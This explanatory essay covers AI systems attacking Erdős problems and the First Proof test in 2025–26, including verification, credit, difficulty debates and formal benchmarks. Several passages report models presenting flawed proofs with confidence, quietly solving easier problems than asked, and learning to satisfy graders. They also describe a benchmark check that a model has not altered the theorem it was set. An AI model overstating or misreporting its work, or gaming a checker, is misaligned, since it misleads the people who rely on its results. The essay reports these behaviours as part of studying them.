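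The arrangement depended on a few people with time to spare. Tao's wiki has a category for claims that nobody has assessed, and before the spring of 2026 it held at most one or two at a time. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the solution to Problem 1196 was widely publicized, the category grew to nearly twenty claims, which Tao called an unprecedented backlog. By August, Tao had stepped away from the Erdős problem community to concentrate on other work, according to Quanta Magazine.

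### What Tao's "verification" consisted of

News reports in January often said that Tao had confirmed or accepted a result. His actual role differed from one problem to the next.

| Problem | How people knew the proof was valid | What Tao did |
|---|---|---|
| 728 | Lean's kernel checked Aristotle's code | Vouched for the AI's autonomy, described the result as in the spirit of Erdős's question, and reported that no earlier solution was known |
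| 397 | Lean's kernel checked it, and school algebra is enough to confirm the identity | "Accepted" it, according to eWeek |
| 281 | Mathematicians read the argument | Commented on how it handled limits, listed it as new, then moved it to the rediscoveries |

For Problem 728, Tao's judgement mattered most on questions that Lean could not answer, and he qualified what he said about each of them.

eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reported the solution to Problem 397 as a milestone, and gave Tao's acceptance as the last step after GPT-5.2's proof and Aristotle's formalization. It didn't explain what accepting the proof had involved. Given the olympiad problem of 2012, it cannot have settled whether the result was new.

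Tao did the most mathematical checking on Problem 281. His remark about the exchange of limits concerns a particular step of the proof, so he almost certainly followed the argument. The Decoder wrote that he "confirms" the proof is "rather different", but he was comparing it only with the published solution. The same article gave 4 January, the day of the partial result on Problem 728, as the date of the first autonomous solution that Tao confirmed.

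### Rewriting a proof and crediting its ideas

In his announcement, Tao was less interested in the solution to Problem 728 than in how quickly people could now use AI to write and rewrite an explanation of a proof, even one they had not found themselves. Writing a readable paper normally takes so much work that later changes are mostly local, such as a new proof of one lemma. Rewriting the whole text also risks introducing errors, but having a Lean proof to refer back to reduces that risk.

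Tao thought a main paper could in future come with many looser AI-written versions for readers who want more or less detail. He still preferred people to write the most essential parts of the main paper.

Quick rewriting also makes it harder to tell from a finished paper who had the ideas in it. Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI", because he did not come up with the ideas in them. When an LLM gives him an idea, he works through it until he understands it, then simplifies and generalizes it. He considers current AI systems clearly better at mathematics than he is, but says his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. His paper on Problem 650 fits this description.

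Others have divided the credit differently. Price and Barreto are co-authors of the paper on Problem 1196, although the main idea came from ChatGPT and other people turned it into a readable proof. The original solution to the unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

### The disagreement over "autonomous"

People also disagreed about when an AI had worked alone. The usual test on the forum was whether a person had contributed any mathematics. The solution to Problem 728 passed this test once Barreto cleared up the misunderstanding about the second argument, although people had told the model that its first answer was not enough.

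Some press accounts used looser language, and others were more cautious. eWeek described Problems 728, 729 and 397 as part of "a wave of autonomous solves". Scientific American, in a passage that Human Progress reprinted, wrote that LLMs had often combined existing theorems "in dialogue with their mathematician prompters". It distinguished these cases from the "at least two" original proofs.

A prompt can help a model even if it contains no mathematics. A request to try again suggests that something may be wrong, and a person who stops at the fifth draft has chosen it over the previous four. Price says he used a single prompt for Problem 1196, but for Problem 851 he had to prompt the model to continue more than 20 times, over perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning. If those prompts contained no mathematical ideas, both attempts pass the forum's test, but only the attempt on Problem 1196 shows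 what the model could do without a person repeatedly deciding that it should continue.

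## Confident proofs and the work of checking them

Liam Price needed other people to check ChatGPT's solution to Problem 1196. He could have learned little from how well it was written, because AI models write up wrong proofs as fluently as right ones. Some journalists call this difficulty "proof by intimidation", a phrase that a mathematician used about an older AI model in 2025, months before the Erdős results.

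### Where "proof by intimidation" comes from

In May 2025, thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley, California, to write questions for FrontierMath, a collection that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that they spent two days looking for questions they could answer but OpenAI's o4-mini model could not, with a prize of $7,500 for each. They found ten, but were surprised by how much the model could solve.

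Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences compared o4-mini's work to that of a very good graduate student, but was concerned that people might trust it too much. He told the magazine that he thought o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation", which works because people get scared when somebody speaks with enough authority. The answer to a FrontierMath question is a number or a formula, which a computer can grade without reading the reasoning, so a model can get the answer right even if its explanation proves nothing.

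Live Science used the phrase *'Proof by intimidation'* in the headline of a February 2026 article about AI proofs in general. Neither the remark nor the headline was a judgement on the Erdős proofs. The Erdős proofs that made the news were mostly valid, though often not new. But the results of Aletheia's December run also include the failures, and 137 of 200 answers were fundamentally flawed.

### Why good writing is no longer a clue

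Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and emphasise the wrong things. Readers could therefore treat bad writing as a sign of a bad proof, but he said AI "has broken that signal".

A made-up example shows how much good writing used to help readers judge whether a proof was correct. Suppose one in five proofs a reader receives is correct, and three-quarters of the correct ones are well written but only a quarter of the wrong ones are. A well-written proof then has about a 43% chance of being correct. If every proof is well written, the chance drops to 20%, the same as for a proof the reader hasn't opened.

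Tao has asked for AI models to state how uncertain they are about their answers. Even rough estimates would help, as long as the answers a model marked as doubtful were wrong more often than the others. In First Proof, the February 2026 test, most answers came without such a warning.

### Ten questions in one week

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from the unpublished research of a team of eleven mathematicians. The team had already answered each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger theorem. The team published the questions on 5 February, put encrypted solutions online, and gave everyone about a week to try the questions with AI.

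None of the ten is an Erdős problem, and most come from fields that Erdős rarely worked in. The scores therefore don't carry over to his problems, but the people checking the answers faced the same difficulty as the volunteers on Bloom's site.

By the following Monday, claimed solutions had flooded the team's email and social media. Many participants did not know the fields well enough to judge what their models had written. Lauren Williams of Harvard, a member of the team, told Scientific American that "90 percent of the time" a model will offer an answer and sound confident about it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who was not on the team, looked over many of the proofs in circulation. He was impressed that a few might be correct, but found most bogus and said the models were producing "a huge amount of garbage".

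### How the wrong answers went wrong

The team also tried the questions on Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro, and the mathematician who set each question commented on the best answer. Some of the mistakes are easy to understand once someone has found them.

Question 8 was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. The best two answers correctly smoothed the surface near each corner, then tried to join these pieces along the edges. One of them wrongly assumed that the regions around the edges need not overlap those around the corners. They must overlap, because every edge ends at a corner. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who had set the question, found this error only after reading the answer carefully. He had known from the start that there must be a gap, because the answer didn't include an explanation of how its separate choices of coordinates fitted together.

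Shmuel Weinberger of the University of Chicago could also reject answers without checking them line by line. His question 7 asked whether a certain kind of group could describe the loops in a certain kind of closed shape. The AI proofs argued that it could not, using only two general properties of such shapes. Weinberger knew of examples that have both properties and a group of that kind, so those two properties alone cannot prove the claim. He also found a false lemma about maps that leave no point fixed. Sliding the whole number line along by some distance is a counterexample.

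Both shortcuts depend on knowing the field well. A reader without that knowledge would have to check every step, and might still accept a false statement that looks like a standard fact.

Other answers solved an easier problem. Question 3 asked for a random process that visits certain states with given long-run frequencies, without using the formula for those frequencies in its rules. The models proposed a standard recipe that builds the formula into the rules and so works for any frequencies. Question 2 asked for a single function that works in every case, but some attempts chose a new function for each case. Only some of these attempts included a statement that they had solved a weaker problem.

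On question 6, one model did report failure. The question is about networks of points joined by lines. A set S of points is "ε-light" if, for any numbers assigned to the points, the sum of the squared differences along the lines inside S is at most ε times the sum over all the lines. Daniel Spielman of Yale asked whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every network has an ε-light set containing at least a fraction cε of its points.

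Gemini claimed to have a proof, but it explained only vaguely how to finish the argument, and Spielman doubted that anyone could repair it. ChatGPT said it could not answer the question but offered a correct bound, that c is at most 1/2, which Spielman could use as it stood. The bound follows from a network of separate pairs of points, each pair joined by a line. If S contains both points of a pair, assign 1 to one of them and 0 to every other point in the network. The only difference is then along the line joining that pair. Because this line is inside S, S accounts for the whole total, which is more than it is allowed. An ε-light set can therefore include at most one point from each pair, or half of all the points, even when ε is very close to 1.

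Some errors are hard even for another AI system to find. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two answers to question 7 from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, one valid and one with a fatal error that the paper calls "highly concealed". The researchers' checking agent used GPT-5.4, which had trouble stating exactly why the step was wrong, because counterexamples are scarce online. To test whether the agent could find the real error, the researchers removed a second proof that depended on the first and added an assumption that specialists take for granted, since the agent might otherwise have objected to something else.

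### How many answers were right

When the team released its own solutions on 14 February, Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI models had given the team confident proofs of all ten results, but that only the proofs for questions 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof for question 9 turned out to exist already.

OpenAI posted its answers the same day. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February the company had withdrawn its claim about question 2, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed the other five. OpenAI got one of the six answers it trusted most wrong, even though it had expert feedback.

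Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, from 16 March, gives the results after a month of checking.

| Who ran the models | Questions that appeared solved | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof team, with public models | 2 | Prompts with no mathematical help |
| All efforts with public models | 3 | Varied |
| OpenAI, with an internal model | 5 | Limited supervision |
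| Google DeepMind, with Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed | None, according to Google |
| OpenAI and Google together | Up to 8, some perhaps only in part | As above |

While supervising the model, OpenAI suggested that it retry promising strategies, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some questions. Judging by their totals, the two companies solved only about three of the same questions.

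Litt said that the models had performed better than he expected but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would overstate a published result they cited, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Abouzaid said it was tempting to think that nobody who understood the words in such a proof could have made the mistake. Experts take longer to find these mistakes because they are used to looking for the errors that people make.

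The first round never had an official score. Four months later, Williams told Johnson that AI had solved about six to eight of the ten problems (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026).

For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. At least two referees read each of the 39 answers without knowing which of four systems had written it. Seven of the ten new problems received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The referees often complained that the answers explained routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing only "standard arguments".

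### Replies to the worry

Computer checking reduces much of the danger that a fluent but wrong proof will convince people. Tao told Live Science that making AI systems write in a formal language would in principle solve most of this problem. The solution to Problem 728 was checked in Lean, so people did not have to rely on how convincing GPT-5.2 Pro sounded. But people still have to check the formal statement, and Lean's library does not yet cover much of research mathematics.

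Kevin Buzzard points out that mathematicians already accept proofs that no single person understands. A paper may have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. The four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, upset people in 1976 because its proof relied on a computer to check thousands of cases, but it is now in textbooks. These are weaker precedents for AI proofs than they seem, because somebody can explain each part of the 20-author paper, and the people who proved the four-colour theorem knew why checking those cases was enough. There may be nobody with that kind of understanding of an AI proof.

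Human proofs can also be convincing but wrong. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 to great applause, but a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took another year to fix.

Some of the confident answers were right. Tamara Kolda, who set question 10 of First Proof, judged the best AI answer better than the solution the team had prepared, because it needed less computation. The AI answer also contained an insight that Kolda found obvious in hindsight but had not seen before. In the second round, one system solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees. Confident AI answers are therefore worth checking if somebody has the time.

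### More claims than people to check them

In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave at Stanford in spring 2026, Tao divides solving a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digesting means finding the main ideas, connecting them to earlier work and working out what else they can be used for. Until about 2025 all three stages were hard, and someone who had spent months finding a proof had usually checked and understood it along the way. AI has made the first two stages much faster but not the third, and Tao calls the result "proof indigestion".

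Tao described the response to First Proof on social media as an early sign of this, and the backlog of nearly twenty unassessed claims on his wiki as the next sign. In his Stanford talk, he paraphrased a typical claim, in which the writer says that they reached a result after using GPT many times, that the draft has passed several AI checks, and that they have no time to verify it carefully but would be grateful for comments.

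Tao blames what he calls an "incentive gap". Mathematicians give credit to whoever is first, so the person who posts a draft can already claim the credit and leave others to check and explain it. Volunteers used to spend an hour on a claimed proof because there were so few. Bloom's site has only a few volunteers, so twenty claimed proofs are a lot for it, though they would not be many for a journal with paid staff and a list of referees.

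The length of a proof matters as much as the number of claims. Bloom told Quanta Magazine in August that people without the background to verify AI output were increasingly posting 100- to 200-page papers after asking an AI to generate, check and write up the proof. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said.

The site could refuse to consider an AI solution without a Lean proof. Tao thinks this would help, but he expects that a flood of formally verified proofs would eventually follow, and people would still have to digest them. He is more doubtful about using AI systems as referees, because models learn to produce whatever satisfies the grader. He would use them only as an extra filter. MathOverflow, the question-and-answer site, restricts AI contributions much more tightly. It has avoided the backlog, but AI has also contributed little there.

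### What a proof is worth if nobody digests it

Tao has compared AI proofs to a helicopter ride that takes a traveller to the destination but skips the journey. The journey matters more than usual for most Erdős problems, because few other results depend on the answer. If nobody learns anything from the proof of an obscure conjecture, its main effect is to change the problem's listed status on a website.

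By contrast, people who worked through the proof for Problem 728 soon strengthened the result. Sothanaphan wrote the prose version because the Lean proof "may not be readily digestible".

AI proofs written in ordinary prose can also be hard to learn from. GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Problem 1196 was about ten pages long, and one of its key lemmas was Mertens's theorem, a standard 19th-century result about prime numbers. A human author would have cited the theorem in half a sentence, but the AI proof contained no indication that the lemma was already known, so readers could easily take it for a central part of the new argument.

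Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds that a proof can be too polished. When people write up an argument, they tend to leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. If an AI system removes these signs, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao proposes that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof incomplete if nobody can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

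Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports a similar objection from David Bessis, a former research mathematician. He argues that checking AI proofs in Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from them, since people can't always follow the code. François Charton of AxiomMath replied that Lean code can also be translated into a readable sketch or list of lemmas. The work on Problem 650 supports Charton, because van Doorn and his co-authors translated the Lean code back and learned how Aristotle had repaired ChatGPT's argument. But this depends on people wanting to do the translation. Tao worries that fewer will, because if an AI system proved a famous theorem in a million lines of unreadable Lean code, anyone who then wrote a clear version would not be the first to formalize it.

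After Tao's talk at Stanford, someone pointed out that mathematicians have always had to digest difficult proofs. The first proof of Szemerédi's theorem, about evenly spaced numbers in large sets, was complicated and opaque, and others later found more illuminating ones. Tao agreed, and said that incomprehensible AI proofs were already inspiring better ones in the same way. But he worried that if AI produced ten or a hundred results as hard as Szemerédi's, there might be only one or two people able to digest them all.

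## Were these only the easiest problems?

None of the AI proofs from the winter of 2025–26 was anywhere near as hard as the proof of Szemerédi's theorem. Tao's wiki calls many problems in the long tail "low hanging fruit", and he thought most of the problems AI had solved alone were of this kind. In November 2026 Liu wrote that the January solutions were "generally regarded as low-hanging fruit".

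### Tao's argument

Tao made the argument in a series of posts over about seven weeks. At the end of November 2025, after Aristotle had solved the easier version of Problem 124, he pointed to a new category of low-hanging fruit, problems that a flaw in the wording makes unexpectedly easy. In his January announcement about Problem 728, he said the tools had improved, but noted that in most earlier cases somebody had later found a solution in the literature. In mid-January he saw a trade-off between AI involvement and novelty. For many of the autonomous solutions, he wrote, there was already a published proof of a very similar result by a similar method. On 17 January he estimated that the tools succeeded on one or two percent of the problems, nearly all of them at the easy end.

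Together these posts make a stronger case than "low-hanging fruit" suggests. Running a model on hundreds of problems costs little, and if it solves one or two percent, those will be the ones that were easiest for it. Most of the solved problems were also obscure enough that no expert is known to have spent much time on them. Nobody had solved them before, but solving them is poor evidence that AI can solve problems that people have tried and failed to solve.

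Google DeepMind's team was just as modest, giving three of Aletheia's four new results its lowest grade for significance. Daniel Litt was blunter about AI mathematics in general, saying in an Epoch AI interview, *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". He thought the main obstacle to high-quality research by AI alone was that models could not carry out long tasks, such as one that takes a person six months.

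People who were more impressed were often judging the tools rather than the mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, for example, expected most Erdős problems to have few wider consequences but valued LLMs for finding results he could use. Litt made a similar distinction in May 2026 in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), where he called the unit distance result the first autonomous AI result that excited him in itself, "as opposed to as a leading indicator". A minor result can still be a sign that the tools are improving quickly, so much of the disagreement over the winter's results was about whether to judge the mathematics or the tools.

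### Why "easy" is hard to judge in advance

People usually call a problem easy after seeing its solution. Before that, they often can't tell whether it has stayed open because it is hard or because nobody has looked at it carefully.

Timothy Gowers, who runs an automatic theorem proving group at Cambridge, suggests measuring a problem's difficulty by the hints an expert would need. Suppose the shortest useful set of hints is k binary digits long, and the expert then needs time t to complete the proof. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2^k possible sets, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. Ten yes-or-no hints give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give about a million. Gowers would also give extra weight to a surprising hint, because experts are unlikely to try it.

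His measure helps explain why solved problems look easy. A reader of the finished proof has all the hints, so only t remains. Someone who judges the problem by how long the proof takes to follow will miss most of the difficulty if k was large.

Litt gives two reasons why a well-known problem may have a short solution that everyone has missed. The people working on it may share a wrong belief about the answer, or the solution may need ideas from a field that few of them know. His examples of famous problems with short, clever solutions are the finite field Kakeya conjecture, which Zeev Dvir proved, and the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved. Litt thinks such cases have been rare but suspects that AI is about to reveal quite a few more.

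This is also why going through a long list quickly can be valuable even if every solution is easy. At Tao's January success rate, one pass through about 700 open problems would produce about ten solutions. A mathematician who gave each problem one day would need about three working years to find the same ten, because nobody knows beforehand which they are. Few mathematicians know all the fields involved, and fewer would spend three years this way. Litt thinks that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from searching whole problem lists, and that this may help people direct their own attention better. Bloom had hoped for something similar when he started his site.

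Using AI on these problems also has drawbacks. Noga Alon of Princeton estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, but he told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because there is "no point anymore". In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in September, Tao wrote that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it first. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas in response.

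### Problem 1196 and the score of a primitive set

GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Problem 1196 in April 2026 was harder to dismiss, because specialists had tried the problem and failed. The problem concerns a score that Erdős introduced for primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The score is the sum of 1/(a log a) over every member a of the set, which is about 0.91 for {2, 5, 9, 21}.

If the set contained every whole number above 1, the total would grow without limit. Erdős proved in 1935 that the scores of primitive sets have an upper limit. He later conjectured that the primes have the highest score, about 1.637, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in his doctoral work in 2022.

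Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets whose numbers are all large. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the highest possible score falls to 1 as the smallest allowed number grows. Many primitive sets score far less. The numbers from 1,000,000 to 1,999,999, for example, score only about 0.05. But the set of all products of exactly k primes, whose smallest member is 2^k, has a score that approaches 1 as k grows, so the limit can't be lower than 1. The best upper bound before April was Lichtman's, about 1.399.

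### How the proof differs from earlier attempts

In a blog post on the result, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Tao (2026) explains the method using chains of numbers in which each divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set contains at most one number from any such chain. If a random process produces a chain, each number n has some probability of appearing in it. The probabilities for the members of a primitive set add up to at most 1, since no chain contains two of them. If the probability for every large n is close to 1/(n log n), then the score of a primitive set of large numbers can't be much more than 1.

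The difficulty is finding a process with the right probabilities. Tao notes that much of the earlier work used one without describing it in these terms. This process divides a number by its largest prime factor at each step, so 12 always leads to 4, then 2, then 1. He and his co-authors call it the Mertens chain.

One can also run the process in reverse, starting at 1 and multiplying by primes that never get smaller. The probability of reaching n is then about 0.56/(n log P), where P is the largest prime factor of n. This favours numbers with only small prime factors. The probability for a power of 2 is 1/n, much more than the 1/(n log n) the proof needs, but for a large prime it is only 0.56 of the amount needed. The method therefore proves only that the score is at most about 1/0.56, or 1.78. Lichtman and others had lowered this bound with further arguments, but not to 1.

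GPT-5.4 Pro's proof instead used the von Mangoldt function, written Λ. Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For any n, adding Λ(q) over all the divisors q of n gives log n. For 12, the nonzero terms come from the divisors 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. Dividing the terms by log n turns them into probabilities. The new process divides 12 by 2 with probability 28%, by 3 with probability 44%, and by 4 with probability 28%.

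This process also tends to remove large prime factors, but it doesn't always remove the largest. When run in reverse from 1, it reaches a large n with a probability very close to 1/(n log n), whatever prime factors n has. For a 50-digit number, the probability is about 1% below that value. A primitive set whose members all have at least 50 digits therefore scores at most about 1.01, and this bound approaches 1 as the smallest member grows.

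Number theorists have long used the formula for log n, so the model did not invent the main ingredient. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on the problem had collectively made "a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem may have been easier than expected. By Gowers's measure, the right hint for this problem would be short but surprising.

### Luck, checking and extensions

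In the forum thread under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, participants discussed whether the model had been lucky. Some tried similar processes, including one that always divides by a single prime. The natural formula for that process gave weights that depended on whether n had repeated prime factors, so they did not match 1/(n log n). One participant pointed out that the von Mangoldt process avoids this for a clear mathematical reason, but still suspected, given how AI performs on similar problems, that the model had found it partly by luck.

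OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning didn't settle the question. The model considered random chains early on, abandoned them, looked for counterexamples and then returned to random chains. The von Mangoldt function doesn't appear in the summary, so nobody knows how the model arrived at its most important choice.

The proof is in much less doubt. The company Math Inc. used its AI system Gauss to formalize a version in Lean. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) give several other proofs in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. They also use the method to prove a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which people in the field had long regarded as a master theorem, and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem.

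AI's role in these extensions varied. Another autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro solved Problem 1217, which asks how many members of a large set can lie on one infinite divisibility chain. For the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, people supplied the chain and the main inequalities, and the model assisted. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer Problem 858, which concerns a variant of primitive sets.

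The solution to Problem 728 had also led to solutions to two other problems, but those used nearly the same numbers and the same argument. The method from Problem 1196 has proved useful for a wider range of questions, including some that specialists had posed independently of Erdős. But it doesn't seem to work for Problem 143, which concerns sets of real numbers that are only approximately primitive and have no obvious system of divisibility chains. In April, Tao called the result on Problem 1196 "a nice achievement" but said that its long-term significance was still undecided.

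### The unit distance problem

On 16 April, Bloom published his "Top 10 Erdős Problems" to correct the belief that all Erdős problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. Some people had concluded this from the earlier AI solutions. The list included the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced a solution to this problem on 20 May.

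Erdős's own construction uses a square grid. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1, which gives about 8n pairs. Replacing 65 with other numbers can give each point more neighbours, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better. He offered $300 in 1982 for a proof or disproof, and later raised the prize to $500. According to Alon, probably everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

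The OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. One can describe Erdős's grid using the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These belong to one of the simplest number fields. A number field is a system of numbers that extends the ordinary fractions, and more complicated fields have a higher degree, meaning that each member takes more fractions to specify. The obvious way to generalize the grid is to choose another field and take more and more numbers from it. Will Sawin explains that this only reproduces Erdős's bound, so a mathematician who tried it would have had little reason to think that other fields could help.

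The model kept the size of the numbers bounded and let the degree grow. Alon and colleagues give a shorter version of its proof, which uses fields from a known construction by Golod and Shafarevich. If f is half the degree, the number of points, n, is at most C^f, and each point has on average at least c^f neighbours at distance 1, where C and c are constants larger than 1. The average number of neighbours therefore grows at least as fast as a fixed positive power of n, which the conjecture rules out.

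In the simple example that Alon and colleagues work out, the power is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so their bound guarantees an average of two neighbours only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. However, any fixed power above zero is enough to disprove the conjecture, and mathematicians improved considerably on the original result within weeks. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that assumes only two earlier results.

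### Was this one easy too?

Gowers wrote that if a person had written the paper, he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals, "without any hesitation". He added that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

Gowers was nevertheless relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture. He had at first mistaken the news for a proof, which he expected would need a major new idea. He could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, though he did not say that this had happened. After seeing the argument, he thought that a fairly short set of hints might have led an expert to much of it. The hints would be to look for a counterexample, generalize Erdős's grid, and then try fields of increasing degree. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove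 the conjecture.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if somebody had brought them together a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as much time on it as they spent studying the AI proof. But she adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble them. Bloom similarly says a mathematician would have needed, among other things, time to work on the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, persistence with other number fields, and enough knowledge of class field theory, the branch of number theory behind the construction.

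Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests that the right hints would not have been enough for everyone. He had looked for a counterexample using number fields but made no progress. He kept their degree bounded because letting it grow seemed intimidating and often fails. He warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Arul Shankar found the proof "very human" in style but also extremely ingenious, and took it as a sign that models can have original ideas and carry them through.

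The result has also had consequences outside its own problem, unlike most of the winter's solutions. Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, which says that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. Their examples use real numbers, and the conjecture for whole numbers is still open.

### How Tao's view has held up

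If people call a problem easy just because an AI has solved it, no result can count against the view that AI solves only easy problems. It is fairer to judge a problem's difficulty by what people knew about it before it was solved.

| Problem | AI solution | Earlier work on the problem | Best result before the AI solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 728 | January 2026 | No known direct attempts, and the original question was misstated | A closely related theorem by Pomerance |
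| 1196 | April 2026 | Several specialists over decades | A bound of about 1.399 instead of 1 |
| Unit distance (90) | May 2026 | Most specialists in the field since 1946 | An upper bound of n^(4/3), unimproved since 1984 |

By this test, Tao described the winter's results accurately. There is little sign that experts had tried and failed to solve the problems that AI solved alone. Nothing since then has made those solutions look harder, and several have turned out to be less original than people first thought.

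The January trade-off between autonomy and novelty was less accurate as a forecast. It lasted about three months, until one prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro produced a method that was new to the study of primitive sets. The unit distance result then broke the pattern more clearly. Tao had only claimed to see a trend in the solutions available at the time, so the people who were wrong were mainly those who treated it as permanent.

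His remark that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach referred to the tools of January 2026, and the record through the end of September is consistent with it. The 91 existing problems newly marked as solved from February to September, whether by people or AI, were only about 13% of those open at the start of February, even though the models had improved a great deal. The remaining problems are not necessarily out of reach, because many may not have had a serious attempt with the newest models.

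In May, Gowers suspected that AI had an advantage on problems that need a surprising connection but not too many separate ideas. He saw no good reason to expect this limit to last even two years. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

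## Later tests with fixed problems and budgets

A count of solved problems may one day settle Gowers's bet, but it doesn't measure how often AI attempts succeed. In early 2026, companies began treating Bloom's site as an informal benchmark. Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that they valued having Erdős's scattered problems in one place. From spring onwards, researchers ran AI systems on problem lists fixed in advance and reported the failures too, as Google DeepMind had done with Aletheia in December.

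### What the announcements leave out

In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao wrote the usual claim about AI as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will manage some research-level tasks with some success rate. People who fill in each "some" differently can argue about AI even when they agree on the facts. Tao said that most of the public evidence doesn't help settle these arguments, because it wasn't gathered under controlled conditions.

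Adamczewski and Bloom cite four shortcomings from the lecture. People announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate, and they often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost. They rarely publish their prompts, so readers can't rule out that a mathematician steered the model. It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, a problem known as contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models seldom attempt the same problems, so nobody can tell which is best or when AI first became able to prove a given result.

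A test can avoid most of these faults if its organisers fix the problems and budget beforehand, give the models no help and report every result. To limit contamination, they can use problems with no known solution, but then they have no answer key. Two earlier tests, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, require objects that a program can check, such as a particular graph. Most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement, and Lean can check such a proof.

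### Google DeepMind's run on 353 formal statements

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues describe the first large test of this kind in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted all 353 Erdős problem statements then in *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's Lean collection.

The system starts from a Lean file that contains a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the marked parts of the file, Lean compiles the result, and any error messages go back to the model. At the end of each session, software checks that the model hasn't altered the theorem. The search stops if 3,000 sessions pass without a proof.

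The full version of the agent can also send gaps in a proof to AlphaProof, which tries to prove or disprove them. The agent keeps a pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper Gemini model ranks by how promising they look, and returns most often to those ranked highest. The ranking is necessary because Lean can confirm finished proofs but can't measure how close unfinished ones are to success.

The full agent resolved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. One was Problem 125, from the same 1996 paper as the harder version of Problem 124. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 form has only the digits 0 and 1, and let B be the same for base 4. The question is whether, for all large N, at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N can be written as a member of A plus a member of B.

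They don't, because powers of 3 sometimes come close to powers of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. Sums of members up to these sizes reach at most 206, while any sum with a larger member is at least 243, so no sum lies between 207 and 242. Similar gaps appear whenever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. The proof uses such gaps repeatedly, at one scale inside another, to show that for suitable values of N the sums cover an arbitrarily small share of the numbers up to N.

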